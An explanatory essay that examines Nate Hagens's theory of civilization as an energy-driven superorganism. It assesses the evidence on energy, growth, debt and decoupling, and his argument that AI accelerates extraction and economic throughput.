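# Nate Hagens on civilization as a superorganism and AI as its amplifier

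## What does Hagens mean by calling civilization a superorganism?

Nate Hagens, an American educator and podcast host, argues that the global economy behaves like a huge, mindless, energy-hungry organism that nobody steers. Biologists call an ant colony a "superorganism" because its members act together so closely that the colony behaves like a single creature. Hagens uses the word for eight billion people and their machines. Since 2023 he has also applied the idea to artificial intelligence, which he at first saw mainly as a way to speed up what the economy was already doing.

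Hagens came to the subject from finance. According to the Post Carbon Institute's *Nate Hagens* (2016), he was a successful Wall Street trader until he left in 2003. He then earned a doctorate in natural resources, with a thesis on how much energy it takes to obtain energy. He directs the Institute for the Study of Energy and Our Future, has taught a course called Reality 101 at the University of Minnesota, and hosts the podcast The Great Simplification.

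### The paper and the books

The main academic statement of the theory is Hagens's *Economics for the future* (2020), an article in the peer-reviewed journal *Ecological Economics*. It covers topics from brain chemistry to central banking in sixteen pages, so most steps in the argument get a paragraph and a citation.

Much of the thinking grew out of Hagens's work with D. J. White, a former oil geophysicist who co-founded Greenpeace International and runs the conservation group EarthTrust. The two met in the comments of The Oil Drum, a website about energy. Interviewing White on The Great Simplification, Hagens credited him with co-writing three books for the Reality 101 course. In 2019 they self-published a collection of essays they had written together, *The Bottlenecks of the 21st Century*. EarthTrust defines a bottleneck as a converging set of dire circumstances through which humanity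 and other species must pass to reach a stable future. Hagens's 2020 paper cites only an essay from this collection for its two boldest claims, that nobody is in charge of the economy and that the superorganism exists as a thing in itself.

The longer treatment is *Reality Blind* (White and Hagens, 2021), an independently published textbook for students in their first years of college. It is the first of two volumes, which Hagens said on The Jim Rutt Show podcast in 2022 cover about 300 concepts, from loss aversion to the creation of money, at a page or two each. An imaginary, friendly alien called Taal comments on each concept. White wrote most of the alien's commentary, and Hagens wrote most of the science.

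The book covers more ground than the paper and a much longer time scale. Its central image is the carbon pulse, the brief period in which humans burn fossil fuels that took hundreds of millions of years to form. White and Hagens also state their moral position more fully in the book. They write that humanity's problems are "not really anyone's fault", but that everyone is complicit in them and responsible for fixing them.

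### From old drives to a global economy

Hagens's theory starts with the individual. He takes from evolutionary psychology the view that people pursue the feelings that accompanied success among their ancestors, rather than trying to maximize their number of descendants. They do so in surroundings those ancestors never knew. Hunter-gatherers won status by providing food, leading or telling stories, whereas people now compete for it largely with cars, houses and holidays. Because status is relative, the competition has no natural end. Hagens cites a 2010 study by Boyce, Brown and Moore in which the rank of a person's income, not its absolute size, predicted life satisfaction.

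Novelty has a similar pull. He writes that a winning trade lights up a stock trader's brain the way finding a nut lights up a chimpanzee's, but the trader never feels full. To illustrate this, he told Rutt about an experiment in which researchers painted a stick to be redder and larger than a real chick and put it in a bird's nest. The mother offered it food ahead of her own young.

Hagens also points to impatience. He reports that when researchers asked people to choose a snack for the following week, 75% chose fruit, but when the snack was for the same day, 70% chose chocolate. He ties this directly to energy because power, in physics, is energy used per unit of time, so people who want their comforts sooner end up wanting more power.

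Evolutionary psychology has many critics, and Hagens does not evaluate the studies he cites. But he recognizes that the drives alone could not explain growth, because humans had the same ones for some 300,000 years and spent nearly all of that time in small, fairly equal bands. Then the way they organized themselves changed. About 11,000 years ago the climate became warmer and more stable, and people in at least seven separate places took up farming. Groups could now produce more food than they needed, and the surplus supported specialists, rulers and eventually states.

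Hagens quotes the writer Ronald Wright's observation that when Cortés landed in Mexico, he found roads, law courts, markets, kings and priests, although the civilization there had developed separately from Europe's for at least 15,000 years. Hagens doesn't state the conclusion, but he presumably means that farming and surplus push societies towards the same institutions whatever their members intend.

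Early farmers measured their surplus in grain, while people now measure it in money, which Hagens treats as a claim on physical surplus. He argues that banks create new claims whenever they lend, and that nothing ties the amount to the availability or cost of energy, even though everything people buy takes energy to provide. He expects credit to run into limits of its own eventually.

In the final step, the larger system shapes the behaviour of the individuals in it. Hagens calls this "downward causation", a term he borrows from Donald Campbell, who wrote about levels of organization in biology. In an economy built around surplus, people who add to the surplus prosper and others struggle, so acquisitive habits spread. Institutions even begin to measure a person's worth by output. Hagens's example is valuing a human life by the present value of the person's future income. This step distinguishes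 the theory from a complaint about greed, because Hagens holds that people are as cooperative as ever and that their cooperation now goes into producing for the market.

Hagens takes his definition from Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), a book about self-organizing systems. A superorganism is a collection of agents that can "act in concert to produce phenomena governed by the collective". He takes from the economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall the argument that farming made humans ultrasocial, meaning that, like some ants, they have a full-time division of labour, with specialists who depend entirely on others for food. The comparison with insects also draws on *The Superorganism* (2008), by the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson.

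### Starlings, people and the empty driving seat

Hagens's favourite illustration is a flock of starlings. Each bird follows three rules: do what your neighbour does, do not get too close, and fly towards the centre. When tens of thousands of birds do this at once, the flock folds and swirls across the sky. Scientists call the flock's shape emergent because no bird planned it and nobody could have predicted it by studying one starling.

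He then proposes three rules for a modern human. The first is to coordinate with other people, in families, companies or nations, to acquire a financial surplus. The second is to do what one's culture approves of, and the third is to spend the surplus on comfortable or enjoyable things that the culture accepts. The rules don't mention growth or carbon, but most of these comforts take energy to provide. When 7.7 billion people follow the rules, they create, without choosing to, an economy that keeps using more energy.

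The comparison with starlings is weaker than it looks. The starling rules come from a computer model that Craig Reynolds published in 1987, which produced a lifelike flock on the screen. Hagens reports no such test of the human rules, and they might well give a different result, because so much depends on what the culture approves of. He partly concedes this when he mentions a Tibetan monk for whom comfort might mean sitting quietly on a wooden bench all day. A billion such monks could follow all three rules and use very little energy.

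In a short 2025 video, Hagens shortened the list to "Seek profit, minimize cost, grow" and applied it to businesses and nations as well as individuals. This version is easier to remember but explains less, because growth is now one of the rules and so can hardly emerge from them. He also dropped cultural approval, the part that might vary, though he still describes the rules as cultural.

Hagens moves from the starlings to his best-known claim. He writes in the paper that, at present, "no one is driving this societal bus", and he rules out billionaires, politicians and any secret cabal. In a passage that *Hive and Distributed Mind* quotes, Hölldobler and Wilson write that an ant colony likewise has no overseer or "brain caste" with a master plan in its head. White went further in his conversation with Hagens, arguing that a mass of people has no consciousness and is more like an amoeba moving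 towards energy and raw materials, while thinking goes on in individual brains and small groups.

Hagens's claim is plausible if it means that anyone who replaced the people at the top would face the same pressure to deliver growth. He can hardly mean that nobody has influence over anything, since a chief executive can close a factory and a parliament can ban a chemical. Rutt described a similar pressure when he said that even billionaires often have to play the game against their will. Hagens thinks that a superorganism could in principle be highly intelligent, but that this one is not.

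### Metaphor or biology?

Hagens is inconsistent about how literally he means "superorganism". In some passages he writes that humanity is "effectively functioning as" a superorganism, or that modern culture "appears as" one, and he likens petroleum to blood. Elsewhere he writes that the superorganism is a thing in itself, with "its own survival instincts that override the individual humans" who make it up.

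The literal reading is hard to defend when the global economy is compared with an ant colony. A mature colony sends out winged queens that found new colonies. Colonies compete for food and territory, and the ones that do well leave more daughter colonies. Most workers never reproduce, so natural selection acts largely on the colony as a whole. Biologists can therefore describe a colony's defences as traits that evolved to protect it. There is only one global economy and it has no offspring, so selection among such economies cannot have given it an instinct for survival.

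Hagens cites Michod and Nedelcu, two biologists who study how fitness moves from lower to higher levels of organization, as it did when single cells stopped reproducing on their own and became parts of a body. Humans have not made this transition, because they still have their own children.

Hagens might answer that selection acted earlier, when farming societies outgrew and displaced hunter-gatherers. That is reasonable as history, and companies and states still compete today. But then competition among the parts explains the pressure to grow, and calling the whole an organism adds little. Hagens also says that energy use rises with economic output roughly as an animal's metabolism rises with its mass. If the pattern holds, it shows that two kinds of supply network resemble each other, which is weak support for calling civilization an organism.

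Civilization counts as a superorganism under Kelly's definition, but only because the definition is so broad that a flock of starlings would also count. Kelly also recounts that the ant biologist William Morton Wheeler adopted "superorganism" to set insect colonies apart from the metaphorical use of "organism", and Hagens has more or less turned it back into a metaphor. His version still contains two useful ideas, that large systems can produce results nobody intended and that they can then shape the people who produced them. Both can be true of an economy that is not alive in any sense.

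### Other versions of the idea

Lisi Krall, whose work Hagens builds on, takes the comparison with ants more literally than he does. In an interview with Della Duncan, *New Ecological Economics* (2018), she describes leafcutter ants, which feed harvested leaves to underground fungus gardens, live on the fungus, and have workers whose bodies differ by job. She regards the resemblance to human farming societies as convergent evolution, in which unrelated species separately evolve the same solution. She also admits researchers have no agreed definition of ultrasociality.

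Hagens begins his diagnosis with dopamine and status, whereas Krall denies that greedy human nature is the problem. She blames economic structure, which she traces from the division of labour to hierarchy and then to a capitalism that must reinvest its profits and expand. She notes that within about 5,000 years of the first farms, probably most people in the new states lived in some form of servitude. She also complains that many ecological economists understand ecology far better than they understand the economy. As a starting point, she suggests a much larger welfare state, because people who worry constantly about money have little room to question the system they work in.

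Carey King, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a book about the idea, *The Economic Superorganism*, which appeared soon after Hagens's paper. King relies more on energy costs and economic data than on evolved psychology, and contrasts what is technically possible with what is socially viable. *Superorganism* (Corning, 2023) is much more hopeful. Peter Corning argues that the emerging global superorganism depends on close cooperation, which he considers the key to human evolutionary success. Writers can evidently use the same word to warn about mindless growth or to argue for a new social contract, which is a reason not to base the argument on the word itself.

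### Is no one to blame?

"No one is to blame for this trap but we are all complicit", Hagens writes in the paper. The political objection is that this "we" includes people with very different shares of consumption and power. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg made the general case in *The geology of mankind?* (2014), before Hagens's paper. They criticized the idea of the Anthropocene, a geological epoch named after humanity as a whole, arguing that a small group of British owners of capital had chosen steam power and that a large part of humanity has had almost no share in the fossil economy. The same objection applies to Hagens's three rules, because the last one assumes a surplus to spend and hundreds of millions of people have none.

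Rutt put a version of the objection to Hagens, asking why people in India or Africa should accept that the rich countries use many times more energy than they do. Rutt estimated that even some movement towards global equity would require the United States, Canada and Australia to cut consumption by about 75%, and Europe by about two thirds. Hagens answered that this would not happen, because people are too tribal to give up so much voluntarily. He expected some convergence anyway, since the richer countries carry more debt and would probably shrink more when growth ended. He said he did not know what to do about equity itself, and he widened the question to include future generations and the other ten million species.

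That may well be right as a forecast, but it does not answer the objection, which concerns who made the decisions and who benefits from them. Hagens's own history includes a fair number of identifiable decision-makers. Economists chose GDP as a measure in the 1930s, and central banks and governments redesigned the financial system after 2008. Hagens says they were "forced" to, but somebody still decided which institutions to rescue and on what terms. He also told Rutt that Europe had done an amazing thing by taxing its fuel heavily, and agreed that the European economy still worked. That looks very much like people steering the economy, if only one part of it. As another example, Hagens credits White with leading the campaign that shut down the world's largest driftnet fishing fleet.

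Hagens responds to the charge of fatalism by saying that biology will not change but culture and economic systems could. In the paper he suggests taxes on non-renewable resources and caps and floors on income, and in the 2025 video he adds local food supplies and mutual aid. Krall is less sure. She says that humans, unlike ants, can reflect on their institutions, but that institutions are hard to dislodge once a society adopts them, and she does not know whether reflection will be enough.

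Rutt thinks the pursuit of financial returns drives everything else, so the financial rules have to change first. Hagens expects the reverse order. He thinks leaders are unlikely to prepare for the end of growth. He expects shrinking supplies of cheap energy and credit to force people into a simpler economy during a period he calls the Great Simplification, and he wants plans and communities to be ready by then. His hope for cultural change therefore depends heavily on his energy forecast.

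## Does the evidence support his claims about energy and growth?

Hagens bases his forecast on the claims that fossil fuels do most of the physical work in a modern economy and that the economy cannot keep growing without using more energy. The first claim is sound, although his best-known figure exaggerates it. The second has so far been true of the world as a whole, but in a weaker form than he usually states.

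### Half a trillion fossil workers

In the 2020 paper, Hagens works out how many labourers it would take to replace the world's fossil fuels. A barrel of crude oil holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. A labourer does about 0.6 kWh of work in a day, roughly what a 75-watt bulb uses in eight hours. A barrel matches some 2,800 days of labour, or a little over 11 years at 250 working days a year. He then adjusts for people converting energy into work 2.5 times more efficiently than machines, which leaves 4.5 years. The world burns fossil fuels equivalent to 110 billion barrels of oil a year, which gives about 495 billion workers. He rounds this up to more than 500 billion, compared with about four billion real workers.

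The number of barrels looks too high. Hagens writes that the global economy runs on a constant 17 terawatts (17 trillion watts). At 1,700 kWh a barrel, that comes to about 88 billion barrels a year, and by his account fossil fuels supplied only a little over 80% of it. Their share is therefore roughly 70 billion barrels, equivalent to 320 billion workers. That is still about 80 fossil workers for every human one, so his general point holds.

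A bigger problem is that physical work is not the same as human labour, as Hagens's own dairy farm example shows. A person milking by hand spends 120 hours a year on each cow. Electric milking machines cut this to 27 hours and use 1,100 kWh per cow, so each hour saved takes about 12 kWh. At that rate, even if a power station could turn all of the oil's energy into electricity, a barrel would save about 140 hours, which is less than a month's work rather than four and a half years. Full automation raises electricity use to 3,000 kWh per cow but saves only another 15 hours, so each of those hours takes nearly 130 kWh.

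Milking takes more attention than strength, and the gap would be much smaller for pumping water or hauling timber. But a lot of fossil fuel heats homes and furnaces, which no number of labourers could do. The comparison shows well how much physical power cheap fuel provides, but it doesn't show how many jobs or how much income would disappear if fuel ran short.

Hagens criticizes what he calls energy blindness, the habit of treating energy as just another input, worth only what it costs. Standard growth models weight each input by its share of total costs, and energy's share is small. He cites Reiner Kümmel and Dietmar Lindenberger, who attribute over 60% of economic productivity in Japan and Germany to energy. But he rejects a full "energy theory of value", because a country with plenty of coal but no factories or skilled workers would produce very little.

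Hagens is right that a low price can hide how much people depend on something. But he writes that "energy can only be substituted by other energy", and Germany's experience in 2022 was a test of that claim. That year it lost Russian gas, which had made up about half of its gas imports. In *The power of substitution* (2023), Ben Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann reported that the country cut its gas use by about a fifth and had only a mild recession. Other fuels replaced some of the gas, but households also turned down their heating, and chemical companies imported energy-intensive products such as ammonia instead of making them. Importing ammonia only moves the energy use abroad, so the German case is weaker evidence about the whole world than about one country.

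### Do GDP and energy rise in lockstep?

Hagens writes that energy use needs to increase "in lockstep" with global GDP. Until the 1970s, he says, a 5% rise in GDP required a 5% rise in energy. He reports a 99.4% correlation between the two from 1965 to 2012, and in the same passage says that the energy used per dollar of global GDP fell from 11 megajoules to 8.

Both figures can be correct. A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, so almost any two quantities that climb steadily for half a century will be highly correlated, even if they grow at different rates. If GDP quadrupled while energy per dollar fell from 11 megajoules to 8, energy use would nearly triple. GDP would still grow faster than energy use, which economists call relative decoupling. In absolute decoupling, energy use falls while GDP grows.

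The paper's comparison with animals also contradicts the claim that energy use and GDP grow in lockstep. Biologists have found that an animal's metabolism rises with its mass to the power of three quarters, and Hagens applies the same rule to energy use and GDP. Under this rule, doubling GDP multiplies energy use by 2 to the power of 0.75, or about 1.68, so energy per dollar falls by 16%. For an economy growing at 3% a year, energy per dollar would fall by about 0.75% a year. The recorded drop from 11 megajoules per dollar to 8 is about 0.7% a year, so the rule fits the data fairly well. However, the rule for economies comes largely from comparisons between countries, such as the one in *Energetic limits to economic growth* (James Brown and colleagues, 2011), and a single economy may not follow the same curve as it grows.

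Hagens could drop the claim that energy use and GDP grow in lockstep and still keep his main conclusion. If GDP grows by 3% a year and the energy used per dollar of GDP falls by 0.7% a year, energy use still doubles in about 31 years, compared with 23 years if there were no decoupling.

It is less clear whether energy use drives growth or growth drives energy use. Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern pooled the many statistical tests of this question in *Is there really Granger causality between energy use and output?* (2014). They found no genuine effect in the literature as a whole. In studies that controlled for energy prices, they did find a robust effect running from output to energy use, which suggests that people buy more energy because they are richer. That counts against the idea that energy is the main cause of growth. It provides little evidence about whether an energy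 shortage would stop growth, since there was no shortage for most of the period.

### What the decoupling studies found

The broadest review, *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions* (2020) by Helmut Haberl, Dominik Wiedenhofer and colleagues, covers 835 studies. Relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon emissions but not for "useful exergy", roughly energy after its conversion into motion, light or usable heat. Lasting absolute decoupling was rare. GDP had grown faster than primary energy use (the energy in the fuel) largely because engines and power stations wasted less energy. This evidence supports Hagens better than his own correlation does.

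The same finding suggests how primary energy could fall while the economy grew. A petrol car turns perhaps a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion, while an electric car uses most of its electricity that way. A coal plant loses more than half of its energy as waste heat, which a wind turbine avoids because it burns no fuel. Switching to electric cars and wind power would cut primary energy without cutting what people get from it, though a country can make that switch only once. Hagens argues that absolute decoupling is impossible because every product starts "with a small fire". That shows production will always need some energy, but the amount per product could still fall quickly for decades.

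An economy can emit less carbon even while it uses more energy. Hagens acknowledges that more than 20 countries had cut their greenhouse gas emissions while growing, but he attributes this to their having moved factories to countries with cheap labour. Later studies account for that by including the emissions from imported goods. In *Is green growth happening?* (2023), Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel included them and still found 11 high-income countries that reduced emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew, so offshoring cannot be the whole explanation. At the same pace, however, these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%.

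Globally, neither energy use nor carbon dioxide emissions have yet decoupled from economic growth in the absolute sense. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2025*, the world economy grew by 3.2% in 2024, energy demand by 2.2% and energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by 0.8%. Energy demand thus grew one percentage point more slowly than the economy, about three times the yearly rate of decoupling that Hagens reports for 2000 to 2012. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project projected that fossil carbon dioxide emissions would rise another 1.1% that year, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes.

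Hagens's case is strongest on materials. Between 1970 and 2010 the extraction of fuels, ores, crops and other natural resources rose from 22 to 70 billion tonnes a year, while the economy grew from $18.9 trillion to $65.6 trillion after inflation. Each dollar of output took about 1.16 kilograms of material at the start and 1.07 at the end, an improvement of 8% in forty years. (The paper gives a kilogram for every two dollars, which is about half of what its own totals imply.)

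### Debt and the Great Simplification

If cheap resources are running down, growth should already be faltering. Hagens says debt has kept it going. If money is a claim on physical surplus, and therefore on energy, then debt, which is a promise to pay money later, is a claim on future energy.

Hagens illustrates this with an imaginary oil field with layers of oil that range from cheap to expensive to extract. A company without loans drills the cheaper layers, and output rises and then declines. With cheap credit, the company can also drill layers that barely pay. Output climbs higher for a while and then drops more steeply, because the extra oil runs out and the next layer is even more expensive. He reports that companies in the Bakken shale, in the northern United States, needed about 750 new wells a year, at $7.5 million each, just to keep production flat.

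He thinks whole economies have done the same. He wrote that debt had grown by more than GDP every year since 1965, both in the United States and worldwide, and that each new dollar of global debt now produced only about 30 cents of growth. If that figure reached zero, countries would be borrowing just to stay the same size.

The oil field is a good model of borrowing to extract something finite. But people also borrow to insulate houses and build solar farms, which leaves more usable energy for later. Debt does not always outgrow the economy either, and it can shrink relative to GDP without anyone repaying it. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2025 that global debt stood at just over 235% of GDP, well below its 2020 peak, partly because inflation had raised GDP in money terms. Hagens's figure of over 300% comes from a different count. But bondholders lost a good deal of purchasing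 power in those years, and his warning that many debts will never be honoured could come true in this way.

Hagens expects the Great Simplification to come when the borrowing stops working. In the paper, he considers GDP in advanced economies likely to fall at that point and as energy quality declines. He would like governments to plan for lower energy use in advance and spend the best remaining fossil fuels on renewable infrastructure, but he doubts they will, so he expects a harder transition. He thinks a simpler life need not be miserable, noting that Americans use 20 times as much energy per person as Filipinos, yet the same share of each population say they are very happy.

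This separates him both from advocates of green growth and from the degrowth movement, which wants rich countries to shrink their economies on purpose. Hagens says in *Growth until not* (2022) that society will keep growing, in ways that are not green, until it can't. The Great Simplification's *Meeting the Future Halfway* (2022) refers to challenges "in the decade ahead", which is about the closest he comes to setting a date.

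### The forecasts since 2020

World GDP fell by about 3% in 2020 because of the pandemic, then grew every year through 2025. The Great Simplification has not arrived, but Hagens set no deadline for it, so this growth does not disprove his forecast. In *The Quadruple Bifurcation*, Hagens (2025) recalled that he had always expected people to notice economic and psychological changes before the energy problems causing them. He may be right, but this makes the forecast harder to test, because inflation and public anxiety have many other causes.

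He was much more specific about oil, and he was wrong. In mid-2020 he began telling audiences he was 90% confident that world crude oil production had peaked for good in November 2018. He repeated the claim in *FAQs from Episodes 1-25* (2022), this time giving the month as October, but added that a peak in oil need not mean a peak in growth. In February 2026, in the episode *Peak Oil (Not!), Peak Dispatchability, and WEF Risks*, Hagens said that production had reached a new record in the last quarter of 2025 and admitted, "Well, I was wrong". The record was for crude oil and condensate, the narrow category he considers real oil, so a change in definitions does not explain it.

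Hagens gave several plausible reasons for the miss: more debt, better drilling with the help of AI, the decision of the oil exporters' group OPEC to pump more, and the delayed effect of high prices in 2022. Forecasts made with 90% confidence should also fail one time in ten, so a single failure proves little. But oil cost less than $60 a barrel when he spoke, at a time when his theory would lead us to expect scarcity. He explained that a price low enough to help consumers is too low for producers to invest. He may be right, but if both high and low prices are signs of depletion, the price of oil cannot be evidence against the theory.

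He did better on renewables, though that is changing. In the paper he argued that wind and solar were adding to fossil fuels, not replacing them, and pointed out that electricity demand grew by more in 2018 alone than all the world's solar panels could supply. The research group Ember reported in *Global Electricity Mid-Year Insights 2025* that solar and wind output grew by 403 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025, while demand grew by 369 and fossil generation fell slightly. Renewables were therefore replacing some fossil fuel in the power sector during those six months.

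Hagens has two replies to this kind of evidence. First, most renewables produce electricity, which he puts at only about 20% of total energy use, so oil and gas can keep growing elsewhere. Second, a grid needs power at the moment people want it. He says the supply of on-demand power in the United States has been declining for almost 20 years, mainly because coal plants have closed, and that filling the gaps takes gas plants, very large storage or extra transmission lines. These costs are real and slow the shift to renewables, but they do not show that it has to stop. He also admitted he had not foreseen American electricity prices rising faster than petrol prices. Electricity prices were nearly flat from 2013 to 2020 and have risen by almost 40% since 2021.

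Some of the paper's political predictions have held up better than others. Hagens expected governments to go on creating money and credit, and in the pandemic they did so on an enormous scale. He described removing environmental protections as one of the few ways left to keep growth going, and the US government has been repealing climate rules since 2025. He also thought governments would turn to programmes like a universal basic income to keep the peace. The Marshall Islands began paying one to every resident citizen in November 2025, but the country has fewer than 50,000 people. Hagens also predicted that voters would favour leaders who promised a better economic future, but he conceded that most liberal politicians promise this too, so it is hard to think of an election result that would have proved him wrong.

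### How growth could end

Hagens returned to the end of growth on 30 October 2026 in "7 Ways Growth Ends", one of his short solo talks. According to the summary on The Great Simplification's *Frankly* page, fossil fuels made possible a historically unusual period of growth, and financial claims can keep expanding for a time while the underlying resources become harder to get. The seven ways include war and other geopolitical conflict, social unrest, ecological damage, catastrophes from outside the system, and failures that spread from one part of the economy to another.

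This forecast is broader than the paper's, which relied on credit and costlier energy. With a longer list, something on it is more likely to happen, but an end to growth would do less to confirm the energy theory. If a war or a pandemic stopped growth for a decade, an economist could explain it just as well without the carbon pulse. Two weeks later Hagens began another set of episodes, "Rules of the Downslope", about society's move from the rising to the falling side of the carbon pulse. In February he had said that crude oil, the pulse's main engine, had not yet peaked.

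Hagens seems to want his reasoning tested. In September 2026, in *Who Broke the World?*, he announced a series called "How Could I Be Wrong", in which he planned to "steelman" each core piece of the Great Simplification thesis, or present it in its strongest form. As of 20 November, The Great Simplification's episode list had no episode under that name. The closest was a talk on 11 September about what would change his mind. The 2018 oil peak was a useful prediction because it included a date and a probability, so anyone could see when it failed. He has not yet made a similar prediction about growth.

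## Why does he expect AI to speed the superorganism up?

In the 2020 paper, Hagens sorts technology into two types. Type 1 uses energy more efficiently, as better power stations do, or supplies it from new sources, as solar panels do. Type 2 replaces human labour, as chainsaws do, or gives people new ways to use energy, as Facebook and Candy Crush do. He writes that Type 2 currently dominates invention, so new technology on the whole raises the world's demand for energy.

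AI belongs to both types. A program that trims a factory's power use saves energy, while one that does an accountant's job replaces labour, and one that generates puppy videos creates a new use for energy. Hagens expects the labour-saving and energy-using applications to outweigh the energy-saving ones. He also expects people to spend what they save through efficiency on other things that take energy.

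### From a turbo button to a larger straw

Hagens developed much of this argument with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who studies catastrophic risks and helped found the Consilience Project, a research and publishing group. *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a conversation on The Great Simplification, combined Hagens's theory about energy with Schmachtenberger's worries about new technology. In it, Hagens compared AI to the turbo button in a video game, meaning that the economy would keep doing what it already did, but faster and with more carbon emissions.

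Schmachtenberger used a thought experiment about the plough to explain why nobody could opt out. People who believe in the spirit of the buffalo refuse to yoke an animal and beat it all day. Their neighbours who plough have more food, raise more children and get through more bad seasons. A technology that gives a competitive advantage "becomes obligate", he said, because groups that go without it lose to groups that use it. In the same way, a company that refuses AI may lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

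This is persuasive where rivals compete directly and nobody can make rules for all of them. But governments can sometimes agree on such rules. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals were cheap and useful. That was easier because industry could make substitutes, and AI has no obvious substitute.

In 2024 Schmachtenberger returned to The Great Simplification to discuss AI and climate, and divided AI's environmental effects into three parts. Data centres use electricity, water, metals and land, though he did not consider them the main problem. Oil and mining companies use AI to find and extract more. AI also helps the whole economy grow, which raises demand for energy and materials even if the growth comes from software or banking.

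Hagens compares faster extraction to using a larger straw. He used the image for debt-funded drilling in 2020 and applied it to AI in March 2024, in *Frankly 56 Transcript*. He reported that shale drillers were using AI to help fracture two or three wells at once, and that a single well could take 10,000 tons of sand.

At that time he doubted that AI would change the world's oil curve much. He said companies were recovering 5 to 8% of the oil in place, and that AI might raise this to between 7 and 10%. Even so, two extra percentage points would mean 25 to 40% more oil from the same rock. Hagens acknowledged that in that case AI would increase the amount of recoverable oil as well as the speed of extraction. By February 2026, he counted better drilling with AI among the reasons he had been wrong about peak oil.

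He has been less consistent about what happens after that. In the 2024 conversation he suggested that a wider straw would bring energy shortages sooner, and that AI's demand for power might finally make the public notice them. In the March talk he had said that AI might keep growth going until damage to the oceans and climate stopped it. Schmachtenberger thought both outcomes were terrible. But fuel is scarce only in the first, so we can't tell from the image of the straw which to expect.

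In January 2025 Hagens included energy in a longer list of AI's dangers. Resilience's *Artificial Intelligence and the Lost Ark* (2025) describes a talk on seven large-scale risks, ranging from greater inequality to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work). He also discussed faster extraction, the loss of human meaning, the break-up of a shared sense of reality and the concentration of power. He estimated that AI would add the equivalent of 100 billion human brains to the workforce, in addition to his 500 billion fossil workers. The notes describe this as an internal estimate with details to follow, so outsiders cannot check it, unlike the fossil figure. By September 2026 he was preparing a list of 20 risks, according to The Great Simplification's *TGS 233 Roman Yampolskiy Transcript* (2026).

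In *Technology and Wealth*, a January 2026 talk subtitled "The Straw, the Siphon, and the Sieve", Hagens extended the image to technology in general. The straw speeds up extraction, the siphon concentrates the gains, and the sieve filters wealth towards humans and away from other species. He counts forests, working ecosystems and social trust as real wealth, so by his definition a technology can raise GDP while making the world poorer. Only the straw concerns throughput, the total flow of energy and materials through the economy. AI could make a few people very rich without increasing that flow, or increase it and spread the gains widely.

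### When does saving energy lead to using more?

The claim that efficiency gains increase consumption depends on the rebound effect, the extra use that follows such a gain. If the extra use is larger than the saving, total use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Hagens predicted in the March 2024 talk that AI would lead to "the mother of all Jevons paradoxes".

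Whether he is right depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI halves the energy needed to make a product whose only cost is energy, so that its price halves too. With an elasticity of 1.3, demand grows by a factor of 2^1.3, or about 2.46. Since each unit takes half as much energy, total energy use rises by 23%. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand grows by only 41% and energy use falls by 29%. At an elasticity of 1 the two effects cancel, so backfire requires an elasticity above 1.

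But energy is almost never the whole cost. If it makes up a fifth of the cost, halving the energy needed lowers the price by only 10%. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, demand then rises by about 15% and total energy use falls by 43%.

Measured rebound effects vary widely. In *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (2007), Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender estimated that extra driving cancelled about 22% of the long-run fuel savings from more efficient American cars between 1966 and 2001, but only about 11% in the last years of that period. Hagens prefers the example of lighting, where people used more and more light as they moved from whale oil and kerosene to LEDs. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson studied three centuries of British lighting and found that demand responded very strongly to price in the nineteenth century, with an elasticity above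 1, but much more weakly by the start of this century. Backfire was likely while light was a luxury, and much less likely once most homes had plenty of it. AI may still be at the luxury stage, which would support Hagens's argument for now.

People can also spend the money they save on other things, so the rebound across a whole economy is larger than for one product. Paul Brockway, Steve Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* and concluded that the economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. That is a serious problem for anyone relying on efficiency alone, but it falls short of backfire.

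Hagens's evidence is that the world has become 36% more energy efficient since 1990 while its energy use has risen by 63%. If he means that energy per dollar of GDP fell by 36%, the economy must have grown by about 155%. Without efficiency gains, the same growth would have raised energy use by 155% too. Efficiency therefore increased total energy use, an effect called backfire, only if it caused more than half of the growth, and his figures don't establish whether it did.

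Hagens has a better argument that doesn't need the Jevons paradox. Suppose AI halves a product's price by replacing workers, while the energy used per unit stays the same. Even a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 would then raise energy use by 41%, because no efficiency gain offsets the extra demand. This is Hagens's Type 2 technology, and it matches Schmachtenberger's point about growth in the whole economy. The argument could still fail if the displaced workers have to cut their spending, or if people mostly buy things that take little energy.

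### Could AI cut emissions instead?

Schmachtenberger began the 2024 conversation with the opposing case. He described the paper *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, which lists uses of AI such as better climate models and more efficient industry. AI can also monitor gas pipelines for leaks, and it might help scientists develop fusion power or much better batteries. He accepted that the sensors and efficiency gains were real but considered most of them marginal, and he saw no good reason to be confident that breakthroughs would come in time. AI systems have become much better at research since then, so his doubt about breakthroughs is the most dated part of his assessment. Even so, companies would need many years to build enough fusion plants to replace fossil fuels.

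The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that widespread adoption of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, several times what it expected data centres to emit. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues put the possible cut at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 from electricity, cars, and meat and dairy alone. Both estimates describe what AI could do if companies and governments chose to use it to cut emissions, whereas Hagens is asking what they will choose under competition. Schmachtenberger pointed out that oil companies were already using AI to make extraction cheaper.

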